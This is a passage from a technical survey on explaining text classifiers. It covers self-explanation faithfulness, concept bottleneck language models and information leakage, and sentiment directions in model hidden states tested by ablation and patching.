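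The small remaining advantage may reflect similarity rather than self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that models are better at predicting models similar to them, but have no further advantage in predicting themselves. Mayne and colleagues took their substitute models only from other families, so a closely related model might have explained the answers just as well.

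Experiments with trained models haven't settled the question either. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models outperformed others trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of edits to a prompt. They point out that Binder's team also found none when models predicted the effect of a planted hint, while another group found one using the same two models as Karvonen's team. The advantage may be fragile, or varied tasks may require more training before it appears.

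Even a genuine advantage might come from recalling learned facts rather than from observing a decision as it happens. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers had fine-tuned to have random preferences. Other models couldn't guess these preferences, but the fine-tuned models could have learned facts about them during training. A fine-tuned model might correctly report a general preference against long reviews without detecting whether length affected its label for a particular review.

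All of these tests observe only the models' inputs and outputs. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, object that such tests can't connect an explanation to the process inside the model, so they look for the stated reason in the hidden states. Asked which country the director of *Persona* came from, a model might answer Sweden and explain that the film was directed by Ingmar Bergman, who was Swedish. The researchers translate some of the model's hidden states into words and check whether Bergman's name appears. For Gemma 2 27B, they found the name from the explanation in 69 percent of cases where the answer was correct and 60 percent where it was wrong. Finding the name shows that the model represented it, but not that the model used it to reach the answer.

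### How an explanation can inform and still hide a cause

Matton and colleagues found explanations that omitted important causes, and Mayne and colleagues found explanations that improved predictions. Both can be true of the same classifier. For example, a classifier might label film reviews by their praise and criticism, as its explanations state, but also label every review that mentions a certain studio as negative, which its explanations never mention. A predictor guessing its labels for 100 edited reviews might get 70 right without the explanations and 90 right with them, with the ten remaining errors all on favourable reviews that mention the studio. The normalized gain would be 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, higher than any of the 18 models achieved.

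Luo and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. They ran both tests on the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, so they knew what had caused the change. The table shows the results for two open models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the researchers' proposed method.

| Model and method | Causal concept faithfulness | Normalized simulatability gain |
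|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary prompt | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B, ordinary prompt | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, uncited concepts removed | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B, uncited concepts removed | 0.92 | 0.13 |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma's explanations made the predictor less accurate, and Qwen's had no clear effect. These results are consistent with the gains that Mayne and colleagues reported, because Luo's team deliberately selected questions that a hidden cause had decided. An average over typical cases can't rule out such a cause. A developer who suspects that a classifier responds to dialect or gender can test this directly by changing that concept and checking whether the label changes.

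Luo and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which a second model removes from the question the concepts that the explanation doesn't cite. The original model answers the shortened question in a fresh conversation, so a hint left out of the first explanation can no longer influence the answer. This worked much better than telling the model to ignore the user's opinion, which raised causal concept faithfulness only to 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for Gemma.

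The method depends on the second model identifying and removing the right concepts, and on the new explanation including the same concepts as the first. It also changes the decision to fit the explanation. That is useful in hiring, where gender shouldn't count anyway, but less useful to a developer who wants to know why a classifier given the whole text removed a particular post, because the second answer is based on a different text.

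## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

A model can write a reason that names a concept with no effect on its label, because nothing requires the label to depend on that concept. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes the label depend on named concepts. Each of its units stands for one concept, such as "superb acting", and the classifier predicts the label from those units alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for image classifiers in 2020, using concepts written by experts. Recent versions for text often get their concepts from language models, which makes them much easier to build but leaves more doubt about what each unit measures.

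### A decision that people can add up

Suppose a review praises a film's superb acting but complains about its thin plot. A language model turns the review into a hidden state, and the concept layer uses this to compute an activation for each concept, say 0.8 for "superb acting" and 0.6 for "thin plot". The final layer multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, here 1.5 and −1.0, and adds the results:

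$$\text{margin} = 0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times (-1.0) = 0.6$$

The margin is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". A margin of 0.6 gives "positive" a probability of 0.65.

Given the two activations, this explanation is exact. The acting contributed 1.2 and the plot −0.6, and setting "thin plot" to zero would raise the margin to 1.2. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and relevance propagation would all give the same contributions, because the last step is a sum with no interactions. The weights are also a global explanation, since they are the same for every review.

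The exactness doesn't extend below the concept layer, where an ordinary language model computes the 0.8 and the 0.6. For "The film is not bad", the final layer might show that a "mild praise" unit determined the label, but not how the model combined "not" and "bad" to activate that unit.

### Five steps to a concept bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) converted pretrained models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 into concept bottleneck models without human concept labels. They call the result a CB-LLM.

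The researchers began by asking ChatGPT for concepts, with one request per label. For negative film reviews, they gave four examples, including "Lack of emotional impact", and asked for 100 more features that often appear in such reviews. This produced 208 concepts for SST-2, 248 for Yelp, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

The second step scores every training text on every concept. A sentence-embedding model $E$ turns a piece of writing into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of text $x$ on concept $c_j$ is the product of the two lists:

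$$S_j(x) = E(c_j) \cdot E(x)$$

These scores can be wrong. A review that complains about a film's humour may score highly on "Great humor", since both are about humour. The third step therefore corrects them using the text's true label $y$. It keeps a score only if the score is positive and the concept came from ChatGPT's list for that label:

$$S'_j(x) = \begin{cases} S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x) > 0 \text{ and } c_j \text{ belongs to label } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

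In the fourth step, training adjusts the language model and the new concept layer together, so that the layer's activations $a(x)$ resemble the corrected scores:

$$\max \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \text{Sim}\bigl(a(x),\, S'(x)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the training set and Sim is a variant of cosine similarity.

Finally, Sun and colleagues set all negative activations to zero, because a negative value for "superb acting" could mean either bad acting or no mention of acting. They then fit the final layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$ to the remaining activations $a^+(x)$:

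$$\min_{W,b} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \text{CE}\bigl(W a^{+}(x) + b,\, y\bigr) + \lambda\Bigl(\alpha \lVert W \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2} \lVert W \rVert_2^2\Bigr)$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is large when the correct label gets a low probability. The second penalises large weights and, with $\alpha$ at 0.99, pushes many of them to exactly zero, so each label depends on fewer concepts. The finished classifier can label a new text without ChatGPT or the embedding model.

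### Accuracy and cost

The table shows test accuracy with RoBERTa as the underlying model. The comparison method combines two earlier designs, the Text Bottleneck Model from *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) and C³M from *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). In both designs, a language model judges how each concept applies to each text.

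| Classifier | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Combined earlier method | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the bottleneck model's accuracy stays within 0.6 points of ordinary RoBERTa's on all four datasets and is slightly higher on two. Without it, accuracy is 1 to 5 points lower than RoBERTa's. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version significantly outperforms the combined earlier method, but in this table it scores lower on three of the four datasets. The statement does hold for GPT-2, where the uncorrected version scored 88.7 percent on SST-2 and the combined earlier method scored 75.2 percent.

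The clearest advantage of embeddings is labelling speed. Embeddings scored all 560,000 Yelp training reviews in 1.6 hours, while Llama 3 8B took 8.1 hours to label the concepts in 1,000 reviews. That makes embeddings about 2,800 times as fast per review. Asking a language model about every concept in every DBpedia text would take more than 266 million calls, so the combined method had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, which probably lowered its accuracy.

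A bottleneck also lets people edit the classifier without retraining it. When Sun and colleagues switched off the Yelp unit for "Overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model, used to test whether one text implies another, classified 79 percent of these reviews as describing something overpriced. Switching off the unit therefore mostly affected the reviews it should have. The percentage of such reviews among those that stayed negative would show how selective the edit was.

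### What the human studies measured

Sun and colleagues tested what they call faithfulness in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three workers answering each question. In the first study, workers saw a concept and the five texts that activated its unit most strongly, and rated how well the texts matched the concept from 1 to 5. The study covered the five most strongly activated concepts for each dataset.

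| Average rating | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 |
| Comparison | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 |

In the second study, workers saw a text, its predicted label and two lists of five concepts, and chose the better explanation. The CB-LLM's list contained the concepts that had contributed most to the prediction. Workers preferred it in 50 percent of judgments and the other list in about 29 percent. The study used five texts per dataset.

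It is unclear what the comparison was. In the paper's main text it is the combined earlier method, but in the appendix it is a random baseline, with randomly chosen texts in the first study and randomly chosen concepts in the second. The sample question in the appendix fits a random baseline, since one of its two explanations for a negative label includes "Excellent odor removal" and "Clean and inviting ambiance". If the baseline was random, the results are much weaker than they look. On SST-2, random phrases from film reviews would have matched the concepts as well as the phrases that activated the units most did.

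People can reasonably judge whether a unit's name fits the texts that activate it, so the first study tests something relevant to faithfulness, but it covers only the strongest activations of the most active units. The second study compares how good the reasons look, so it measures plausibility.

### Do the units learn concepts or labels?

Some of the CB-LLM's explanations are odd. For a complaint that a $25 haircut now costs $32, the five largest contributions included "Excessive ads" and "No valet service". For a restaurant review that praised the food and the helpful staff, they included "Engaging podcasts" and "Clear signage for directions". The lists are exact accounts of what these units contributed to the final sum, although neither review mentions podcasts or valet parking.

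The correction step may be the cause. For a positive review, it keeps the score of every positive concept that is even slightly similar to the text and sets the score of every negative concept to zero. A unit named "Engaging podcasts" can therefore come close to its targets by detecting praise of any kind. In the example of the superb acting and thin plot, a positive label would set the target for "thin plot" to zero, even though the review criticises the plot. If the unit matched that target exactly, the margin would be 1.2 instead of 0.6, and the explanation would omit the criticism.

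The accuracy figures are consistent with this concern, since the correction adds nothing about a text's content except its label and raises accuracy by up to 5 points. The correction therefore partly trains the concept layer to recognise the label. The test is still fair, because the classifier never sees the labels of test reviews.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) provides further evidence from rerunning CB-LLM on AG News. CB-LLM's concept-label purity, which is high when concepts go closely with single labels, was 0.82, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for the other concept-based models tested. High purity doesn't prove that units detect labels instead of their named concepts, though, since a unit that accurately detects "team rankings and standings" would also respond almost only to sports news.

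Other examples suggest that the units do learn some content. The SST-2 unit for "Clever and unexpected humor" responded most strongly to phrases about humour, including one that mocks a film for assuming that "knees in the crotch" are funny. A unit that only detected praise would not have responded strongly to that phrase. The Yelp classifier could recognise praise and criticism in the same review. It labelled one review negative because of the high price, but switching off "Overpriced" changed the label to positive because of "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes".

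The units therefore seem to respond to both the concept and the label, in unknown proportions. One test would be to shuffle the corrected scores among training texts with the same label, then retrain. The scores would still reveal the label but no longer describe the text. If accuracy stayed at 94 percent, the classifier would not need the concepts to reach it.

### How extra information gets through

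A unit can detect its concept correctly and still pass on information about something else, which is called leakage. Suppose a classifier has units for "superb acting" and "fine performances", which mean the same thing. Both have an activation of 0.8 when a review praises the cast, but the second rises to 0.9 if the review is also short. If their weights are −10 and +10, a short review scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 1 and a long one scores 0. The length of the review therefore determines the outcome, although the explanation lists only two concepts about acting.

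Concept activations can carry information beyond the concepts themselves because they are graded. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this with images of handwritten digits and the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also reflects other differences between images. The probabilities held far more information than the two concepts, including information useful for a task to which the concepts were irrelevant.

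According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers first found leakage in models that learn their concepts and labels together, and later in models that learn the concepts first. CB-LLM also learns its concepts first.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A unit's activation $\hat{C}_i$ leaks information about the label $Y$ if it reveals more about the label than the true concept $C_i$ does:

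$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By this standard, CB-LLM's training targets already contain leakage. People sometimes praise the acting in a film they disliked, so true praise for the acting doesn't settle the label. After the correction, any score above zero for "superb acting" does.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accuracy alone won't reveal whether a model's concept activations contain information beyond the concepts themselves. Its test ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest by how well their true values correlate with the label, then trains linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on. A few weakly related concepts should predict the label poorly. If classifiers using the model's activations for those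 concepts do better than classifiers using the true values, the activations must contain extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a stricter test for leakage. Before retraining a model, the researchers gave each image the concept labels of another image, so that the labels were unrelated to the picture and its class. A bottleneck that still classifies well after this must be using other information. Their own model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" bottleneck leaked strongly because its final layer used class information contained in continuous activations. CB-LLM's final layer also uses continuous activations, and Sun and colleagues took their similarity measure from the label-free design, so CB-LLM would be a good candidate for the same test.

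The simplest remedy is to replace graded activations with a few fixed values, such as −1, 0 and 1, which removes small differences like the one between 0.8 and 0.9. Penalising large weights also helps, because the trick with the two acting concepts requires weights of 10 and −10.

Researchers can also train the final layer on true concept values instead of the model's activations, but this can give worse results. Tan and colleagues compared three ways of training text bottlenecks on restaurant and film reviews with human concept labels. Learning the concepts and final labels together gave the best results for both, although researchers first found leakage in models trained this way. Ordinary fine-tuned models were generally still more accurate than any of the bottlenecks.

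If the list of concepts lacks something the task requires, a model can reach high accuracy only by leaking information that the concepts don't name. Bhan, Choho and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by adding important concepts one at a time until the set is complete. A small language model provides the concept labels. Other designs place unnamed units beside the named ones, which keeps accuracy high but lets information bypass the concepts.

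Sun and colleagues needed unnamed units for a version of CB-LLM that writes text. To keep these units from sharing control of the text's concepts with the named ones, they trained a small classifier to detect the named concepts in the unnamed units, and trained the unnamed units so that the classifier would fail. With this training, raising a named concept's activation produced text of the intended kind 82 percent of the time on SST-2, compared with 57 percent without it.

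### Concepts scored by asking a language model

Text Bottleneck Models use fixed concept values and far fewer concepts. Ludan and colleagues had GPT-4 propose concepts based on the classifier's mistakes. For example, if a three-star and a five-star restaurant review both praise the food and the atmosphere, a classifier with only those two concepts can't tell them apart. If only the three-star review complains of a limited menu, GPT-4 could then suggest "Menu Variety". They kept a new concept only if it improved predictions on a sample of the training data, and stopped after 30 rounds.

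For each text, GPT-4 answers a question about each concept and quotes the relevant passage. The program converts each answer to +1, −1 or 0, and a linear layer combines the values. The table shows accuracy on some of the 12 datasets, most of which have 250 training and 250 test texts. On a dataset of that size, a one-point difference is two or three texts.

| Task | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 with up to 10 examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
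|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (average of three datasets) | 89.6% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| AG News | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Fake news | 75.5% | 84.2% | 95.0% |

The bottleneck works best for sentiment, which divides naturally into separate opinions about food, service or price. Fake news is harder to divide because whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum can't represent that kind of dependence between concepts.

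Three of the researchers also inspected the concepts and judged 25 percent redundant and 15 percent leaky, meaning that the concept restated the task. "Customer Recommendation", one of the most influential concepts for Yelp reviews, seems close to leaky, because asking whether a customer recommends a restaurant is almost the same as asking for the star rating.

Crowd workers then answered the same concept questions as GPT-4. The median correlation between their scores and GPT-4's was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for fake news. One of the fake-news concepts was "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 scored without access to any outside source.

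In this design, each concept score comes from a prompted classifier, and the quoted passage is a self-explanation. All the doubts about prompted models therefore apply here too, though the questions are narrower and people can check the answers more easily. This design is also much more expensive than CB-LLM, because the number of GPT-4 calls for each new text grows with the number of concepts.

In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) predict the label only from the similarity between texts and concepts, without training a concept layer. This suits tasks with few examples, but the similarity scores themselves still need explaining.

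### Adjectives for hate speech

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a bottleneck from adjectives such as "insulting", "sexist" and "conciliatory", which social scientists had selected. It detects hate speech and counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. For each adjective, the program asks Llama 3.1 8B whether it describes the text. Instead of sampling an answer, it adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell "yes":

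$$v_j = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{"yes" tokens}} p\bigl(t \mid \text{question about adjective } j \text{ and text } x\bigr)$$

The same text always gets the same scores, but the method needs access to token probabilities.

In the final step, a gate multiplies each score by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on all the other scores, and a small neural network with a hidden layer then chooses the label. The explanation lists the adjectives with the highest rescaled scores. This shows what entered the network, but not whether an adjective counted for or against the label. The explanation therefore lacks the exact contribution of each concept, which a concept bottleneck can give when its final step is a weighted sum.

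The model's macro-F1 averaged 0.685 across five datasets, compared with 0.713 for the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. It scored higher than XLM-RoBERTa on two of the datasets, but lower (0.63 against 0.75) in distinguishing seven kinds of reply to hate speech.

Shuffling the scores for "insulting" across a set of German posts lowered macro-F1 by 0.037, which is good evidence that the classifier used that adjective to find offensive posts. Shuffling the scores for most other adjectives made little difference. Random selections of about 100 adjectives also worked nearly as well as the full list. Many adjectives overlap in meaning, which may be enough to explain this, but leakage could also explain it, because graded scores on almost any set of adjectives might reveal the label.

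Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues each rated the explanations for eight replies. They considered 42 percent of the adjectives relevant, 30 percent possibly relevant and 28 percent irrelevant. For replies that stated facts, 62 percent of the adjectives were rated relevant, compared with only 25 percent for replies that asked a question. Adjectives describe tone well but may be less suited to describing what a reply does.

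### Concepts read from several layers

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor's Gated Concept Adapters, from November 2026, read concepts from several layers of the language model instead of only the last. At each chosen layer, a small network converts every token's hidden state into a short list of concept values and scales each value by a gate between 0 and 1. The program then averages the values over the tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others. For each label $k$, the classifier computes a weight $a_{k,\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$. The contribution of concept $j$ at that layer is

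$$\text{support}_{k,\ell,j} = a_{k,\ell}\; c_{\ell,j}\; w_{k,j}$$

where $c_{\ell,j}$ is the concept's value and $w_{k,j}$ its learned weight. These contributions and a bias add up to the logit. However, the layer weights themselves depend on the concept values, so changing a concept can have a larger or smaller effect than its support suggests. The training uses no concept labels, and the researchers name the concepts only afterwards.

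| Task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuned encoder | Adapters trained with the encoder | Adapters added to a fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions (macro-F1) | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| AG News (accuracy) | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Toxic comments (F1, main label) | 71.6 | 70.8 | – |

The loss was largest for emotions, especially rare ones. Adding the adapters to an encoder that had already learned the task recovered most of the loss. This helps an organisation that wants to inspect its existing classifier, although the new final layer changes the classifier slightly.

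To check that the predictions depended on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten concept values with the highest support to zero. In the emotion task, this lowered the label's probability by 28 percentage points, while zeroing ten random values lowered it by 0.1 points. But the probability fell by 37 points in a control model trained without the penalties meant to make the concepts distinct. The test removes the values that contribute most to the logit, so a large drop is almost guaranteed, whatever those values represent. The researchers say the result shows that the model relies on the values but doesn't prove that each one is a clean concept.

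Researchers can also use the adapters to change a classifier's behaviour. A toxicity classifier's score often changes just because a comment mentions a social group. Ranjbar and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and learned only a new scaling factor for each concept and a small bias correction for each label. After this adjustment, replacing the group named in a comment with another changed the toxicity logit by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. The F1 score for toxicity fell from 70.8 to 69.8, and the classifier became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless comments that don't.

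## Where sentiment is held inside the model

The hidden states of an ordinary language model must contain something that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, even though the model has no layer of named concepts. Researchers with access to those hidden states look for numbers in them that vary with sentiment, then change those numbers to see whether the label changes.

### A direction in hidden-state space

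If a hidden state had only two numbers, we could draw it as a point on a sheet of paper. A property is a *direction* in that space if moving the point that way increases the property.

Suppose the first number rises with praise and the second is higher for shorter reviews, and that favourable reviews also tend to be short. Favourable reviews average (2, 1.5) and unfavourable ones (−2, −1.5). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $v$ = (0.8, 0.6). A hidden state's score along $v$ is

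$$s = h \cdot v = 0.8\,h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$$

A favourable review at (3, 1) scores 3, and an unfavourable one at (−2, 1) scores −1, so the direction sorts them correctly.

That only establishes a correlation. If the later layers compute the label from the first number alone, the second number will still sort many reviews correctly, but changing it will never change a label. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene. *Ablation* removes the score along the direction, and *directional patching* replaces it with the score $s'$ from another text:

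$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - s\,v, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + (s' - s)\,v$$

Ablation moves the favourable review from (3, 1) to (0.6, −0.8). Its score along $v$ is zero, but its first number is still positive, so the label stays the same. Patching in the unfavourable review's score gives (−0.2, −1.4), which flips the label. Ablation failed to change the label because $v$ mixes praise with length. Ablating along (1, 0), the direction the label depends on, would have reduced the first number to zero.

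### The experiment of 2023

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, all tiny by today's standards. They filled a template with positive or negative words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and left the model to complete a conclusion about the movie. They then looked for a sentiment direction in the hidden states of the adjectives, using five methods:

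- subtracting the average negative hidden state from the average positive one;
- sorting the hidden states into two clusters without using the labels, and joining the clusters' centres;
- taking the direction along which the hidden states vary most (principal component analysis);
- training a linear probe to tell positive from negative, and using its weights;
- training a direction so that patching along it changes the model's output as much as possible (distributed alignment search, or DAS).

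In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 to any of them.

For the patching test, the researchers took film-review phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that Pythia 1.4B labelled correctly, and matched them into 460 pairs of equal-length phrases. They swapped the score along the direction in a single layer and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped. The table gives the best layer for each method.

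| Source of the direction | Flips, template sentences | Flips, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Most of the methods found directions that track sentiment, but on real film reviews these directions flipped the label less than a fifth of the time. DAS did about three times as well because it searches for a direction that affects the output. Its perfect result on the template sentences is therefore unsurprising, and the film reviews are the better test. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit its training data and push hidden states outside their normal range.

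The ablation test ran Pythia 2.8B on reviews that contained a comma and that the model had already labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62 percent. Since guessing would give 50 percent, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. This is good evidence that the model's labels depended on the DAS direction, though the remaining 12 points above chance must have come from something else.

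### Sentiment gathered on commas and full stops

A decoder predicts the label at the last position, so information about "superb" has to reach that position. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads at the last position read it directly from the word. Other heads first copy the sentiment to the second occurrence of "movie", a neutral noun, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this gathering of sentiment on neutral tokens *summarization*.

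In the film reviews, Pythia 2.8B held much of the sentiment information at commas. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing each comma's entire hidden state with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points.

A second experiment compared the commas with the words before them. The model read short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. It then predicted whether one of them feels excited or nervous. The researchers patched in values from a story with the preferences reversed. Patching the whole clause reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 75 percent, compared with 38 percent for the words alone and 37 percent for the commas alone. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed because the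 model might otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas.

The full stops ending each preference mattered more when irrelevant text followed them. Without that text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. When 22 tokens were added after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15.

These results make word-importance maps harder to interpret. In "The cast is superb, and the ending surprised me", a map may give the comma a score of zero because a comma expresses no opinion. The map may then correctly show which words supplied the evidence, but not where the model stored that evidence before using it. If deleting the comma does change the label, the map will give it a high score, which a reader may dismiss as noise or filter out with the other punctuation. In an attention map, heavy attention to the comma can look like reliance on punctuation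 when the model is using an opinion stored there. Relevance propagation can trace the comma's share back to "superb", but the finished map then no longer shows that the information passed through the comma.

Later work suggests that larger models also carry sentiment on neutral tokens. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 messages in which a marriage had been going either well or badly, followed by identical text about an anniversary party. In the later layers, scores along a "happy" direction differed between the two versions throughout the identical text, and very strongly at the colon that introduces the model's reply. Across another set of prompts, emotion scores at that colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. These measurements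 show where the information was present, but the researchers did not test whether a sentiment label depended on it. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that combining all the tokens' hidden states gave a better reading of sentiment than using the last token's alone.

### Tests on newer models

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between positive and negative texts is captured by a single direction in a model's internal representations. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, they had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average difference pointed almost the same way for new events as for those used to find it, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98. But for individual pairs, this shared direction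 accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared difference. Part of the rest varied consistently with tone and audience.

This is consistent with a sentiment direction, because a positive and a negative text can also differ in ways that don't affect the label. Du and colleagues also shifted Llama's hidden states along tone directions from which they had removed the sentiment direction. GPT-4o judged that the output matched the target tone better than the control outputs in 92.8 percent of comparisons, and 98.7 percent of outputs kept the requested sentiment. So the sentiment direction describes a small part of a review's hidden state, though that part may matter most for the label.

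Removal tests on newer models give different estimates of how much the label depends on such a direction. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged the hidden states of about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing it everywhere reduced accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 points for Llama 3 8B, 15.8 for Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 for Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions reduced it by at most 0.88 points on average.

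However, Radwan measured accuracy with a separate probe trained on the unaltered hidden states, so these losses don't show what would have happened to the models' own labels. Setting a score to zero can also move every text to the same side of the probe's threshold. That may have happened with Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell to 50.5 percent, about what a classifier would get by giving every text the same label.

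In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) measured two Qwen2.5 models' own preference between "positive" and "negative". They also found directions for eight emotions inside the models. A probe given only the scores along these directions classified tweets with 89 to 91 percent accuracy. The researchers then removed the directions at one layer.

| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B |
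|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion directions removed completely | 9.3 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Extra loss compared with random removal of equal size | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Removing the emotion directions changes the hidden states far more than removing the same number of random directions. For the stricter comparison in the second row, the researchers therefore scaled down the emotion removal until both changes were the same size. The effect on tweets remained statistically significant, but the effect on SST-2 did not. A probe can therefore easily detect sentiment in directions that have little effect on the model's answer.

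The small losses could also have other explanations. The size-matched test removed only about 40 percent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20 percent in the larger one. Khan and colleagues also left the instruction tokens unchanged, and the model may already have copied sentiment to them by that layer. Other copies may exist too, since *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes emotion directions as redundant and spread across layers. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by removing their direction everywhere.

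Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states, is weaker evidence than removing a direction, because it can create states that no real text would produce. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger made it incoherent. Radwan could steer the sentiment of text written by Llama and Mistral models, but not by Qwen or Gemma models, even though a probe could detect sentiment in all four families.

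### Negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm

Hidden states can show what happens to a word like "bad" in "not bad", even when a Shapley score of zero hides it. Tigges and colleagues followed 27 negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail", through GPT-2 small. Between the first and tenth layers, the sentiment score changed sign for 78 to 100 percent of these words, depending on how the researchers had found the sentiment direction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar scores at the emotion word in early layers. In later layers, the score for the negated version fell to nearly zero.

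Both results show when the change happens, but not which parts of the model cause it. Tigges and colleagues suspect the feed-forward layers, which they hardly studied. A decoder can't revise its representation of "bad" if the negation comes afterwards, as in "Bad? Not at all," so it has to combine the two at a later token.

When a review praises the acting and criticises the plot, the model has to keep track of which opinion applies to which. Two experiments provide evidence that models do this for people. In the stories about parties, Pythia had to give each character the right preference. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote texts about two people with different emotions and found that, when a text referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. Neither experiment shows how a model weighs conflicting opinions to reach a single label.

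The closest these studies come to sarcasm is a set of dialogues in which a character hides an emotion. A probe trained on these and other dialogues identified the hidden emotion from 15 options with 76 percent accuracy. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion, so the probe may only have learned quirks of the training dialogues.

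### How a prompt's labelled examples are used

Prompts for classification often include a few reviews with their labels before the review to be classified. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the examples' label words collect information about the preceding text in early layers, and that the model uses this information at the final position in later layers. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

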